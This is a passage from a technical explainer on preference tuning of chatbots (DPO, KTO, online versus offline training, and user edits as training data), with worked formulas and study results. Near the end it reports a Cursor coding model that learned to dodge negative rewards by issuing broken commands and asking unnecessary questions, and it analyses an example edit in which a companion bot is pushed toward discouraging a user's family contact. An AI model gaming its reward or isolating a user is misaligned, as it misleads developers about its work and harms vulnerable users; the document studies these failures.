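The term $\log Z(x)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$. In the earlier example of two replies with reference probabilities of 50% each and rewards of 1 and 0, $\pi^*$ gives the better reply a probability of 62% when $\beta = 2$ and 99.995% when $\beta = 0.1$.

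For a real chatbot nobody can compute $\pi^*$ this way, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible reply. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, \rho^*(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad \rho^*(x,y) = \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

So the reward of a reply is $\beta$ times the log-ratio $\rho^*$, which measures how much more probable the best policy makes the reply than the reference model does, plus a term that is the same for every reply to that context. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the unknown term cancels:

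$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\Big( \beta\,\big[\rho^*(x,y_w) - \rho^*(x,y_l)\big] \Big)$$

The last step is to put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, which turns $\rho^*$ into $\rho_\theta$, and to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. That gives the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\Big( \beta\,\big[\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big] \Big)$$

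This is the reward model's loss from earlier, with $\beta$ times the log-ratio as the score. Computing each term requires only the probabilities that two networks assign to two stored replies.

### One pair in numbers

Let $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original experiments. At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are 0, the modelled preference is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that after some training, the preferred reply's log-probability has risen by 2 nats (units of natural logarithm) relative to the reference model, and the other reply's has fallen by 3. The preferred reply is now 7.4 times as probable as before, and the other is about a twentieth as probable. The margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$, so the modelled preference is $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$ and the loss is 0.47.

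Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the other, with a weight of $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. This weight is 0.5 at the start, 0.38 in the example, and 0.05 once the margin reaches 3, so pairs the model already orders correctly gradually stop affecting training. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the model could degenerate. A larger $\beta$ makes the weight shrink sooner. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same changes in probability would give a margin of 2.5 and a loss of 0.08.

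The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability, so it would also be 0.47 if the preferred reply's log-probability had fallen by 1 nat and the other's by 6. DPO can therefore lower its loss while making preferred replies less likely. The loss also has no term for replies outside the pair.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. They had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones, and DPO's summaries won 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's 26%. The evidence on dialogue is weaker, because the researchers could not get a publicly available PPO model to beat an untuned base model with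 2.8 billion parameters. They instead compared DPO with a stand-in for PPO that used a reward model to pick the best of 128 replies, and DPO did about as well.

### Learning from a thumbs up or down

DPO needs two replies to the same context, and most chat logs contain one. A user who presses thumbs down has not said what would have been better. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for this kind of record. They named it after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Write $\rho$ for the reply's log-ratio $\rho_\theta(x,y)$, as in DPO. The loss is the average of $\lambda_y - v(x,y)$, where

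$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(\rho - z_0)\big) & \text{if the reply was marked good} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \rho)\big) & \text{if it was marked bad} \end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ is the policy's divergence from the reference model, and $\lambda_y$ is the weight for the reply, either $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$. With $\beta = 0.1$, $z_0 = 1$ and both weights set to 1, a good reply whose log-probability has risen 2 nats relative to the reference model contributes a loss of $1 - \sigma(0.1) = 0.48$, and a bad reply whose log-probability has fallen 3 nats contributes $1 - \sigma(0.4) = 0.40$. If the policy makes the good reply more likely only by changing its behaviour broadly, $z_0$ rises too and the loss hardly falls. To reduce the loss, the policy has to learn what distinguishes good replies from the rest. Computing $z_0$ exactly would require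 generating new replies, so the researchers estimate it by pairing each context in a batch with a reply to a different context.

The two weights compensate for lopsided data. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that the good examples together carry between 1 and 1.5 times the weight of the bad ones. With one thumbs up for every ten thumbs down, $\lambda_D$ should be 10 to 15 times $\lambda_U$. Favoring the good examples reverses the loss aversion in prospect theory, where a typical person weighs a loss 2.25 times as heavily as a gain. The researchers suggest favoring the bad examples instead when avoiding bad replies matters most, as with toxic language.

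KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, although it received less information. On school mathematics problems, one model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO on the same data. It scored 50.0% when KTO used only one reply from each pair. In another test, the researchers removed up to 90% of the good examples, and KTO still did better than DPO did with all of them.

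Noise may be part of the explanation. KTO barely updates on an example whose log-ratio is far from the reference point, which limits the harm from mislabelled replies but can also keep the model from learning from difficult examples. DPO can also do badly when people disagree. Suppose 60% of users prefer reply A, 40% prefer reply B, and the reference model makes B 100 times as probable as A. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy that minimizes DPO's loss still makes B 1.7 times as probable as A. In the same case, the KTO update raises the probability of A relative to B.

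Most of these experiments split curated preference pairs into single replies, counting every winner as good and every loser as bad. Thumbs data from a live app would be a harder test. The votes in the BlenderBot 3 log, for example, were much less reliable than those labels. Still, KTO removed a practical obstacle, because an app can collect single reactions without showing a user two replies.

### Same judgements, different replies

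DPO and the three-step recipe aim at the same objective, but in practice they did not always produce equally good chatbots from the same judgements. Lambert, who has used DPO for several open models, calls it far simpler and cheaper and estimates that it reaches about 80% or more of the final performance. By 2024 researchers were arguing about what explains the remaining gap, and in particular whether a model must train on replies that it has just written.

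"Fresh" here refers to the replies, not the human judgements. In the online methods under comparison, the policy writes new replies and a model trained on the old judgements scores them. No person adds any information after training starts, so it is not obvious why fresh replies should help.

At Google DeepMind, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of training online rather than offline in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used the same loss throughout, a relative of DPO called IPO, and one set of preference labels for each of four tasks: summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and side-by-side chat comparisons. In place of people, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences labelled the initial data and judged the final results. The offline policy trained directly on the labelled pairs. For the online policy,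 the researchers first trained a smaller preference model on those pairs, then used it to label the policy's own outputs.

Both versions improved at first and then got worse as they moved further from the reference model, another case of reward overoptimisation. The online version was generally better at a given divergence, and its best result was higher on all four tasks, with the largest gaps on summaries and helpfulness.

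The team then tested five explanations, and the most instructive test concerned variety. They saved every pair from the online run, shuffled them, and trained an offline policy on them. This policy saw the same replies and labels as the online one, but in three of the four tasks it did little better than ordinary offline training. In the fourth, chat comparisons, it came close to the online result. Light shuffling did no harm, so the replies evidently need to be only roughly current.

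Training on better replies did not close the gap between offline and online tuning either. When both replies in every pair came from a fully trained online policy, offline training improved only slightly on the starting model. Pairs worked better when at least one reply came from the starting model. Plain SFT on the winning replies also left a gap on most tasks. The gap shrank slowly as policy size increased, up to 11 billion parameters.

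The offline policies learned to pick the preferred reply in a recorded pair 60 to 70% of the time, while the online policies stayed at about chance. Yet the online policies wrote better replies. How accurately a policy ranked recorded replies was almost unrelated to the quality of the replies it wrote, which should worry anyone who monitors offline training by its loss.

These policies were small (most had 770 million parameters), and no person judged the final output. But the experiment was unusually well controlled, so a difference in data or tuning is unlikely to explain the gap.

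### What the recorded replies must cover

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, approached the same gap with proofs about how much coverage each method needs. They assume that the recorded replies came from the reference model. Global coverage then holds with constant $C$ if, for every possible policy $\pi$,

$$\max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

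This requirement is severe. If the reference model gives some reply one time in a million, a policy that always gives that reply has a ratio of a million, so $C$ must be at least a million. Local coverage requires this bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO has no performance guarantee without global coverage. With it, DPO's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error, on recorded replies, of the reward implied by the policy. Reinforcement learning with a reward model needs only local coverage, provided that the reward model's scores are bounded.

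Their counterexample needs only three replies. As an illustration, suppose the reference model gives replies 1 and 2 a probability of 50% each and never gives reply 3, and people like 1 and 2 equally, with a reward of 0. The best policy is then the same as the reference model. Now suppose a small error in DPO gives both replies a score of −0.01 instead of 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, each probability is multiplied by $e^{-0.1}$ and falls to 45.2%, and the remaining 9.5% goes to reply 3. The DPO loss on the recorded pairs is unchanged, because both log-ratios fell by the same amount.

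An online method would detect this immediately. It computes the KL penalty on replies that the policy writes, which would include reply 3, and the penalty for reply 3 is unlimited. DPO's derivation includes the penalty, but training enforces it only on the replies in the log. Edited replies may fit the assumption even less well, because a user wrote one reply in each pair.

The theorem is less informative about the size of the gap. Real language models give every reply some probability, so reply 3 would be very unlikely rather than impossible. The online guarantee is also loose. It keeps the divergence below $2R/\beta$, where $R$ is the largest possible size of a score. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 20 nats, which would allow even a policy that always gave a one-in-a-million reply, since its divergence would be 13.8 nats.

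For a practical test, Song and colleagues added a single ingredient to DPO. Their method, HyPO, trains on the recorded pairs as before, but the current policy also writes fresh replies, which nobody labels or scores, and the KL penalty is computed on these. GPT-4 judged summaries from the two methods against human-written ones:

| Model size | Method | Win rate | Divergence from reference model |
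|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

Fresh replies therefore helped even without fresh scores, although HyPO remained below published PPO results. This also suggests a way to reconcile the two papers. Tang and colleagues concluded that coverage alone can't explain the gap, because a shuffled log with the online run's full variety did not close it. But that log still doesn't contain the replies the offline policy itself has started to produce, and the penalty has to act on those replies.

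### How fresh is fresh enough?

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), working mainly at Meta, used DPO to tune Llama 3.1 8B, an open chat model. They varied how often the model that wrote the replies received the latest weights, from never (offline training) to after every update (online training). They also tried GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method that scores each reply against the average of several replies to the same prompt.

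A program checked the answers to mathematics problems, and a reward model scored the replies to general requests taken from real conversations with ChatGPT. The last two columns below show scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two tests of general helpfulness, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training | Maths problems solved | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 39.4 | 38.2 |
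| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9% | – | – |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2% | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO improved on the starting model in every test, but refreshing the replies during training added much larger gains, especially on AlpacaEval. In mathematics, refreshing them every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them after every update, with margins of error of a point or two. Online DPO and GRPO performed similarly, so the loss function seems to matter less than the source of the replies.

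The experiment doesn't establish that companies can train in rounds, with a new log every few weeks. On general requests, the researchers found a refresh every 100 updates too unstable with their settings, and a company may make far more updates between releases. They also varied only the age of the replies. Meta has separately tested the age of the prompts.

The gains from online training also came with drawbacks. The reward model gave higher scores to long replies, and the policies' replies grew longer as training went on. The model trained online only on general requests fell from 47.4% to 35.0% in mathematics. Training on general requests and mathematics together avoided this drop, and that model scored 57.3%.

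### The dispute in 2026

Newer work mostly confirms the advantage of fresh replies, but little of it concerns chatbots in everyday use. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) reports that DPO on the current model's replies outperformed DPO on older ones and improved steadily from round to round, while some existing methods got worse with more rounds. It also proves that two rounds are enough if developers choose which replies to compare using a certain statistical design, which they can compute before training.

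Online training's advantage also appears outside language. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compares online and offline DPO on a protein structure model, using different numbers of calls to a scoring program. With 100 calls, the two versions hardly differed. With 1,000, the online version reached 0.708 on a scale of structural similarity, while the offline version stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every number of calls tested. If chatbots behave similarly, a small developer with few judgements would lose little by training offline, though results from a single protein are weak evidence for that.

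For image generators, *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) found that online DPO beat offline DPO by 3 to 19 percentage points on all five of its measures. With SFT, however, copying recorded images worked better than copying the model's own, because the recorded images were of higher quality. This makes sense, since SFT trains the model to imitate its examples, whereas DPO uses the contrast between two replies and benefits when both resemble what the model would produce. A log of excellent human-written replies may therefore be better material for SFT than for DPO.

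The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out that online preference tuning is also limited, because it can only choose among replies that the model already produces. It reshapes existing behaviour more than it adds new behaviour. A human-written reply in a log can show the model something it would hardly ever have tried.

The evidence now supports the view that, given the same judgements, training on roughly current replies usually works better than one long pass over old ones, though the replies need not be new at every step. It is still unclear how stale the replies can become in a commercial product, or what mainly causes the gap in performance. The question has also become somewhat less urgent. According to Lambert, DPO dominated open models in 2024, but attention then moved to rewards that a program can check and to training models as agents, while work on human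 preferences continued more slowly.

### Why developers still use fixed datasets

The plainest reason to train offline is that it takes less computation, since DPO on stored pairs needs no text generation during training. Lanchantin and colleagues, who did generate replies during training, set aside 8 of their 40 high-end processors for it. Generation takes more computation when a single attempt has many steps, as it does for research agents, which search the web and write up what they find. *OffSeeker* (2026) argues for training these agents offline. Its developers had a model that had been through SFT attempt each task several times, paired the two best attempts with the two worst, and stored about 21,000 such pairs for DPO. This is offline training on the model's own recent replies, the kind of data that Tang and colleagues found most useful.

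The evidence that offline training is more stable is mixed. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists stability among DPO's advantages, and Ethayarajh and colleagues call the older method slow and often unstable. But Lanchantin and colleagues saw frequent sudden failures in DPO training and had to adjust the optimiser to reduce them. Online training had a different problem in mathematics, where the model's choice of next token became much less varied. DPO does have fewer components, and a developer can rerun a failed job on identical data.

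A fixed dataset also allows people to inspect what the model will learn from before training starts. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues removed personal information from the training prompts and accepted no more than 200 prompts from any one customer. A company with a log of user edits could do the same, and could also look for abuse or for a few users who supply most of the rewrites. In online training, the replies don't exist until the run is under way, and the run can go wrong overnight if nobody is reading them, as happened with OpenAI's sign error in 2019.

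In the three-reply example, reviewers who read every recorded pair would find nothing wrong, because none of the pairs includes reply 3. To find it, they would have to sample replies from the tuned model before release.

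## 2023 to 2025: user edits as training data

A log of user edits is a fixed dataset of reply pairs, one written by the bot and the other by a person. Much of the research on such logs concerns tools that draft documents for professionals, who correct the drafts anyway as part of their jobs. Only some studies used edits by real users. Others paid annotators to improve replies, or had a language model simulate a user and edit according to preferences the researchers had written. Results from annotators and simulated users are weaker evidence of what a commercial log contains.

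### What an edit shows and what it misses

*Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) describes a tool for drafting medical notes that summarised two conversations as "chest pain". The patient had reported more chest pain in one and said there was none in the other. The people checking the notes changed the first summary to "Confirms chest pain" and the second to "Denies chest pain". A thumbs down would have given the same signal in both cases. The edits show that the patient's answer was missing and supply it.

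Unedited replies are harder to interpret. Misra and colleagues call them empty edits and give them an edit cost of 0, the same as for a perfect reply. But users also leave a reply alone when they overlook a mistake or don't think it's worth fixing. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye doctors answer 144 questions about cataract surgery, some from scratch and some by revising a language model's draft. The drafts were mostly accurate, but the researchers saw signs of automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's suggestions. An error accepted this way is logged as an empty edit.

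Not every edit improves the text. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), supervising physicians reviewed notes written by a medical chatbot and by human clinicians in test scenarios. They saw a clinically significant reason to edit in 40% of cases. Many of the edits only shortened the notes, and an independent panel that compared edited and unedited notes found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care.

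Some people also edit far more than others. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with the final notes for 34,726 patient visits at a Californian health system. Of the 207 clinicians, four made no measurable changes to the drafts' vocabulary, 175 edited it moderately and 28 edited it heavily. The heavy editors cut 133 lay terms on average, and the moderate editors cut 17. If all of them had handled the same amount of text, the 28 heavy editors would account for 56% of the lay terms cut, so a model tuned on the pooled edits would mostly learn their habits.

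These clinicians were finalising medical records, which may be why nearly all of them edited. Nobody has to approve a companion bot's replies, so a much larger share of its users probably never edit.

### Learning from the deleted words

Yao and colleagues used edits by real users. Ten physicians had recorded their consultations in an app, and doctors and scribes had corrected the app's summaries during their normal work, without instructions from the researchers. The training set had only 1,279 short summaries, from seven of the physicians. On average, the edits changed about 6% of the tokens.

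SFT on the edited summaries would ignore what users had removed. Yao and colleagues therefore designed a loss called SALT (sequence alignment (un)likelihood training), which first lines up the two versions and sorts their tokens. In one of their examples, a user changes "patient takes one aspirin daily" to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". The user has kept "patient" and "aspirin", deleted "takes", "one" and "daily", and added "doesn't", "want", "to" and "take". Training should make the kept and added words more probable and the deleted words less probable:

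$$L = -\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{kept, added}} w_t \log p_t \;-\; \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{deleted}} w_t \log(1 - p_t)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to token $t$, given the conversation and the preceding tokens of the version that contains it, and $w_t$ is a weight. With a weight of 1, an added word contributes a loss of 2.3 if the model gives it a probability of 0.1, and 0.1 if the model gives it 0.9. For a deleted word, these two figures are reversed. (This formula follows the paper's stated aims. The printed version attaches the second kind of term to added words as well.)

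The next table shows how closely the tuned model's summaries matched the edited ones, measured by shared words and by shared medical terms. The last column gives the shared-word score on the model's original training data. "Replay" means mixing some of that data back in.

| Training | Words | Medical terms | Words, older data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning on edits | – | – | 36.1 |
| SFT on edited summaries | 57.8 | 61.0 | 34.3 |
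| SALT | 58.4 | 62.1 | 34.8 |
| SFT with replay | 59.6 | 62.5 | 35.6 |
| SALT with replay | 60.4 | 63.4 | 36.3 |

Penalising deleted words helped a little, but the margins of error for SFT and SALT overlap. Replay helped more. It also reduced the forgetting caused by tuning on the edits alone, which had made the model worse at its original task. All the scores measure closeness to what users wrote, not whether the users were right.

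Yao and colleagues also compared SALT with DPO on GPT-2, using each edited summary as the winner and the original as the loser. SALT scored 39.4 for shared words, SFT 38.1 and DPO at best 37.9. They suspected that DPO did badly because it penalises the whole losing summary, although most of its words also appear in the winner. The words before the first change do cancel out in DPO's loss. After that point, the same word has a different context in each version, and training raises its probability in the edited summary and lowers it in the original.

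### Annotators who improve the better reply

Meta collected edits for Llama 3, a family of open models, from annotators rather than users. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), each annotator saw replies from two different models, chose the better one and rated how much better it was on a four-level scale. The annotator could then improve the chosen reply by rewriting it or telling the model what to fix. Part of the data therefore ranked three replies, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

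Such a ranking contains three preference pairs. Meta trained its reward model on these rankings, then used the model to choose SFT examples by picking the best reply from a set of typically 10 to 30 candidates. An annotator's edit could therefore influence the chatbot even if the chatbot never trained on the edited text.

Meta had good reason to rank the edited reply first, because the annotator started from the better of two replies and was asked to improve it. A user starts from whatever the bot said and changes it to suit their own purpose. Ranking user edits first assumes that users edit replies as Meta's annotators did.

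Like Yao and colleagues, Meta had trouble with text that appears in both replies of a pair. During DPO, the special tokens that mark the end of a turn were in every winner and every loser, and some models began to repeat themselves or stop abruptly. Meta suspected that the loss was raising and lowering the probability of these tokens at the same time. Meta left the tokens out of the loss and added an SFT term with a weight of 0.2 to keep the winning replies from becoming less probable. Pairs made from light edits share much more text than this, so they are likely to need similar precautions.

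### A written description of the user's taste

Yao and colleagues warned that they could not tell whether a user had corrected an error or followed a personal preference. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, concentrated on personal preferences and left the model's weights alone. In their framework, PRELUDE, the system infers a description of what the user likes, such as "bullet points, brief", and adds it to the prompt. The aim is to keep the total edit cost low over many tasks. Their algorithm, CIPHER, handles each task as follows:

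1. Find the past tasks most similar to the new one, and retrieve the descriptions stored with them.
2. Have the language model merge these into one description.
3. Write a draft with that description in the prompt.
4. If the user changes little, store the description with the new task. Otherwise, ask the model what preference would explain the edit, and store the answer instead.

In the main test, GPT-4 simulated the users by editing drafts to fit preferences that depended on the type of document. For example, news articles were to be retold as stories for young children, and Wikipedia pages as bullet points. The system was not given the preferences or the document types. The table gives the total size of the edits, in tokens, over 200 documents, averaged over three runs. For methods with several versions, it shows the version with the smallest total.

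| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all tasks, updated constantly | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Similar past edits shown in the prompt | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preference given in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. With a single preference description for all tasks, summaries needed more editing than with no learning, because a preference that suited one kind of document made the others worse. A trainer who pools edits from different situations without recording what distinguished them could have the same problem.

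Gao and colleagues ran a small test in which three volunteers edited the system's summaries to fit preferences they had been assigned. The total edit cost was 211 with CIPHER and 98 when the system knew the true preference. Because the preferences were assigned, even this test doesn't show how well CIPHER would infer a person's own preferences, which may be inconsistent or change over time.

Gao and colleagues did not change the weights because fine-tuning a separate model for each user is expensive and can undo safety properties that developers tested before release. The user can also read and correct a written description.

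### Marking faults and letting the model rewrite

Rewriting long replies is hard work, so in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had the model do it. Four recruited annotators read pairs of replies from Llama 3.1 8B to demanding questions about a document. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and chose the better reply. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked passages per reply and only 0.5 liked ones.

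The same Llama model then revised each reply one disliked passage at a time, from beginning to end. A reply with four disliked passages became a chain of five versions, and each revision formed a preference pair with the version before it. The 277 annotated replies gave 1,303 such pairs. Since the model wrote both replies in every pair, the preferred ones should be closer to what it can already produce than a person's rewrite would be.

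The researchers tuned the model on different kinds of pairs and had people compare the results. The scores are Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

| Training data | Elo rating from human judges |
|---|---|
| None | 1383 |
| SFT on the final rewrites | 1377 |
| Ordinary choices between two replies | 1465 |
| Original against version with first fault fixed | 1525 |
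| Original against final rewrite | 1612 |
| Every step of the chain, cut to 277 pairs | 1620 |
| Every step of the chain, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 |

The best method leads ordinary choices by 169 points, which corresponds to winning 73% of the time. This lead is statistically significant, though only narrowly with the human judges. The method's 22-point lead over full rewrites is not significant, so most of the benefit seems to come from having a targeted rewrite at all, and the intermediate steps seem to add little if anything. SFT on the same rewrites did not improve the ratings, which suggests that training had to include the contrast with the original.

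Marking passages took little extra time. Annotators spent 455 seconds on a pair of replies when they marked passages and 419 seconds when they only chose the better reply, presumably because choosing already required careful reading. Different annotators seldom marked the same passages. CH-Wang and colleagues regard this as evidence of varied preferences rather than error, since annotators did not have to list every fault.

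DPO again worked poorly on near-identical pairs, and using it to train on single steps sometimes made the model degenerate completely. The researchers instead used a related loss designed for such pairs. They also question the chain itself, because a half-revised reply may be worse than the original if its style or argument no longer fits together.

### Three readings of the possessive reply

The user from the earlier example, who had quarrelled with their sister, changed "That sounds hard. Would you like to call her tomorrow?" to "Stay with me tonight. You don't need her."

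As an SFT target, the possessive reply has a loss of 13.8 if the model gives it a probability of one in a million, and 9.2 if training raises that probability to one in ten thousand. The suggested phone call doesn't appear in this loss.

When the record is used as a preference pair, the DPO loss falls only if the possessive reply becomes more likely, relative to the phone call, than it was in the reference model.

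The edit cost of 8 comes from the cheapest word-by-word alignment of the two texts:

| Bot's reply | User's version | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| That | Stay | 1 |
| sounds | with | 1 |
| hard | me | 1 |
| Would | tonight | 1 |
| you | You | 0 |
| like | don't | 1 |
| to | need | 1 |
| call | (deleted) | 1 |
| her | her | 0 |
| tomorrow | (deleted) | 1 |

If the bot had written the possessive version, the user would presumably have left it alone, at a cost of 0. Training to reduce edit cost under a KL penalty multiplies each reply's reference probability by $e^{-c/\beta}$, where $c$ is the expected cost, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With $\beta = 2$, the phone call's probability shrinks by a factor of 55 relative to the possessive reply's. If the reference model made the phone call 1,000 times as probable as the possessive reply, the best policy would make it only 18 times as probable.

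All three readings therefore count the possessive reply as the better one. Misra and colleagues combine the readings because each has different statistical weaknesses, and in their tests with simulated users the combination worked better than any single reading. Combining them can't help here, because all three depend on the user's version being an improvement.

The more detailed methods would each use this record differently. SALT would lower the probability of "call" and "tomorrow", but also of "That sounds hard", which the user may not have minded. Aligning words works well when most of the text survives, as in the medical notes, but here only "you" and "her" survive, by coincidence. CIPHER would write a description, perhaps "prefers short, affectionate replies" or "wants a partner who discourages family contact", and use it only in similar chats with this user. CH-Wang and colleagues'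 method would have the user give a reason. If the user had highlighted the question about calling and ticked the box for a tone that didn't fit, the model might have written something warmer without dismissing the sister.

### What real users' edits contain

Recent studies of real edits suggest that much of what users add is unsuitable for training, even when it is correct. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,000 patient visits from an AI note-taking product used in more than 50 medical specialties. It estimates that over 45% of the edited notes contain at least one change that the model's input doesn't support. For example, a doctor might add a test result that arrived later or something a colleague mentioned. These edits are correct, but a model that learns to produce such details without the information will make them up.

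To test this, Jeong and colleagues needed data they could publish, so they simulated the edits by having GPT-5.5 revise drafts of hospital summaries to match what clinicians had written about the same patients. SFT on the edited summaries made three small open models cover more of what clinicians consider important, but their accuracy on a five-point scale fell from 2.3 to 2.1, from 3.4 to 1.9, and from 2.9 to 2.0. When the researchers undid every unsupported edit before training, the models kept much of the improvement in coverage with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners who compared summaries for ten patients broadly agreed, judging the original model's summary better supported by the records than that of the model tuned on raw edits in eight cases, but better supported than that of the model tuned on filtered edits in only one.

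The possessive reply could be an edit of this kind. Perhaps the user knows that the sister has been cruel for years but never typed it. A friend could then reasonably say "You don't need her." But the log contains only a quarrel, so the model would learn to say this to anyone who mentions a quarrel.

Separating corrections from personal taste proved harder than finding unsupported facts. For one of the models, the program that sorted the edits agreed with clinicians on 78% of judgements about whether the input supported an edit. It agreed with them in 13 of 25 cases on whether an edit was a general improvement or a personal preference. The clinicians were unanimous in only 16 of those 25 cases.

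Personal differences can be large even among people doing the same job. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) estimates that using one clinician's reply to a patient as another's draft would save only 24% of the editing. The best models in the study, one of them fine-tuned for the task, would save 25 to 26%. By this measure, they are already as close to a given clinician as a colleague is, and more pooled data may not bring them much closer.

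Some companies filter user edits before training on them. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) describes a system that logs how support staff correct AI-written notes. A language model and human reviewers compare each note before and after the edit, and only clear improvements are used for SFT and preference tuning. The system leaves out other edits because, according to the paper, they may reflect a personal habit or the needs of one case.

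How users edit a chatbot's text also depends on their responsibilities. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced parts of an AI draft, they added expressions of uncertainty more often than they removed them. Tuning on those edits would probably make a model more cautious. Clinicians have reason to prefer caution because they are responsible for the medical record, but someone privately rewriting a companion chatbot's lines may want less of it.

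A related signal in programming tools is whether users keep the code that an AI agent wrote. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes one such tool, described turning users' reactions into rewards and releasing a retrained model as often as every five hours. The agent's changes then remained in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But the model also learned to avoid negative rewards without writing better code. It issued broken commands, which were not penalized, and asked unnecessary questions instead of making changes that users might reject.

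## 2023 to 2026: behaviour that the tuning data does not control

A model can learn to rank every recorded pair correctly and still behave worse in conversations that the records don't cover. Researchers have found several ways this can happen, and in some of them every training example is harmless. They studied preference pairs, example replies and votes rather than logs of user edits, so applying their results to edits takes some inference.

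### When both replies become less likely

DPO trains on the gap between two replies. If training multiplies the preferred reply's probability by $f_w$ and the other reply's by $f_l$, the DPO loss for that pair is

$$L = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{f_l}{f_w}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the two results below have the same loss:

| | Before | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply | 40% | 80% | 20% |
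| Other reply | 40% | 8% | 2% |
| Some third reply | 20% | 12% | 78% |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Either way, the preferred reply ends up ten times as probable as the other. But in result B, the model usually gives a third reply that no one has judged.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the preferred replies become less probable even though the loss falls. They produced it by training models on a single pair of one-word replies, in a task where the model had to say whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" became much more likely. Llama 3 8B, trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", became more likely to reply "Maybe", "No" or "Never". When "Yes"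 was preferred to "No", "Yes" also became less probable, but the probability went mainly to variants such as "yes", which is harmless.

This happens because the network's last layer holds a vector for each token, and DPO pushes the model in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Other tokens become more or less likely depending on how well their vectors line up with that difference. Suppose each vector has two numbers, and the first measures how negative the word is. The preferred token "No" is (2, 1), the rejected token "Never" is (3, 1), and "Yes" is (−2, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 0), which points away from negative words. Its dot product with "Yes" is 2, so "Yes" becomes more likely.

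For longer replies, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the vectors inside the network:

$$\text{score} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

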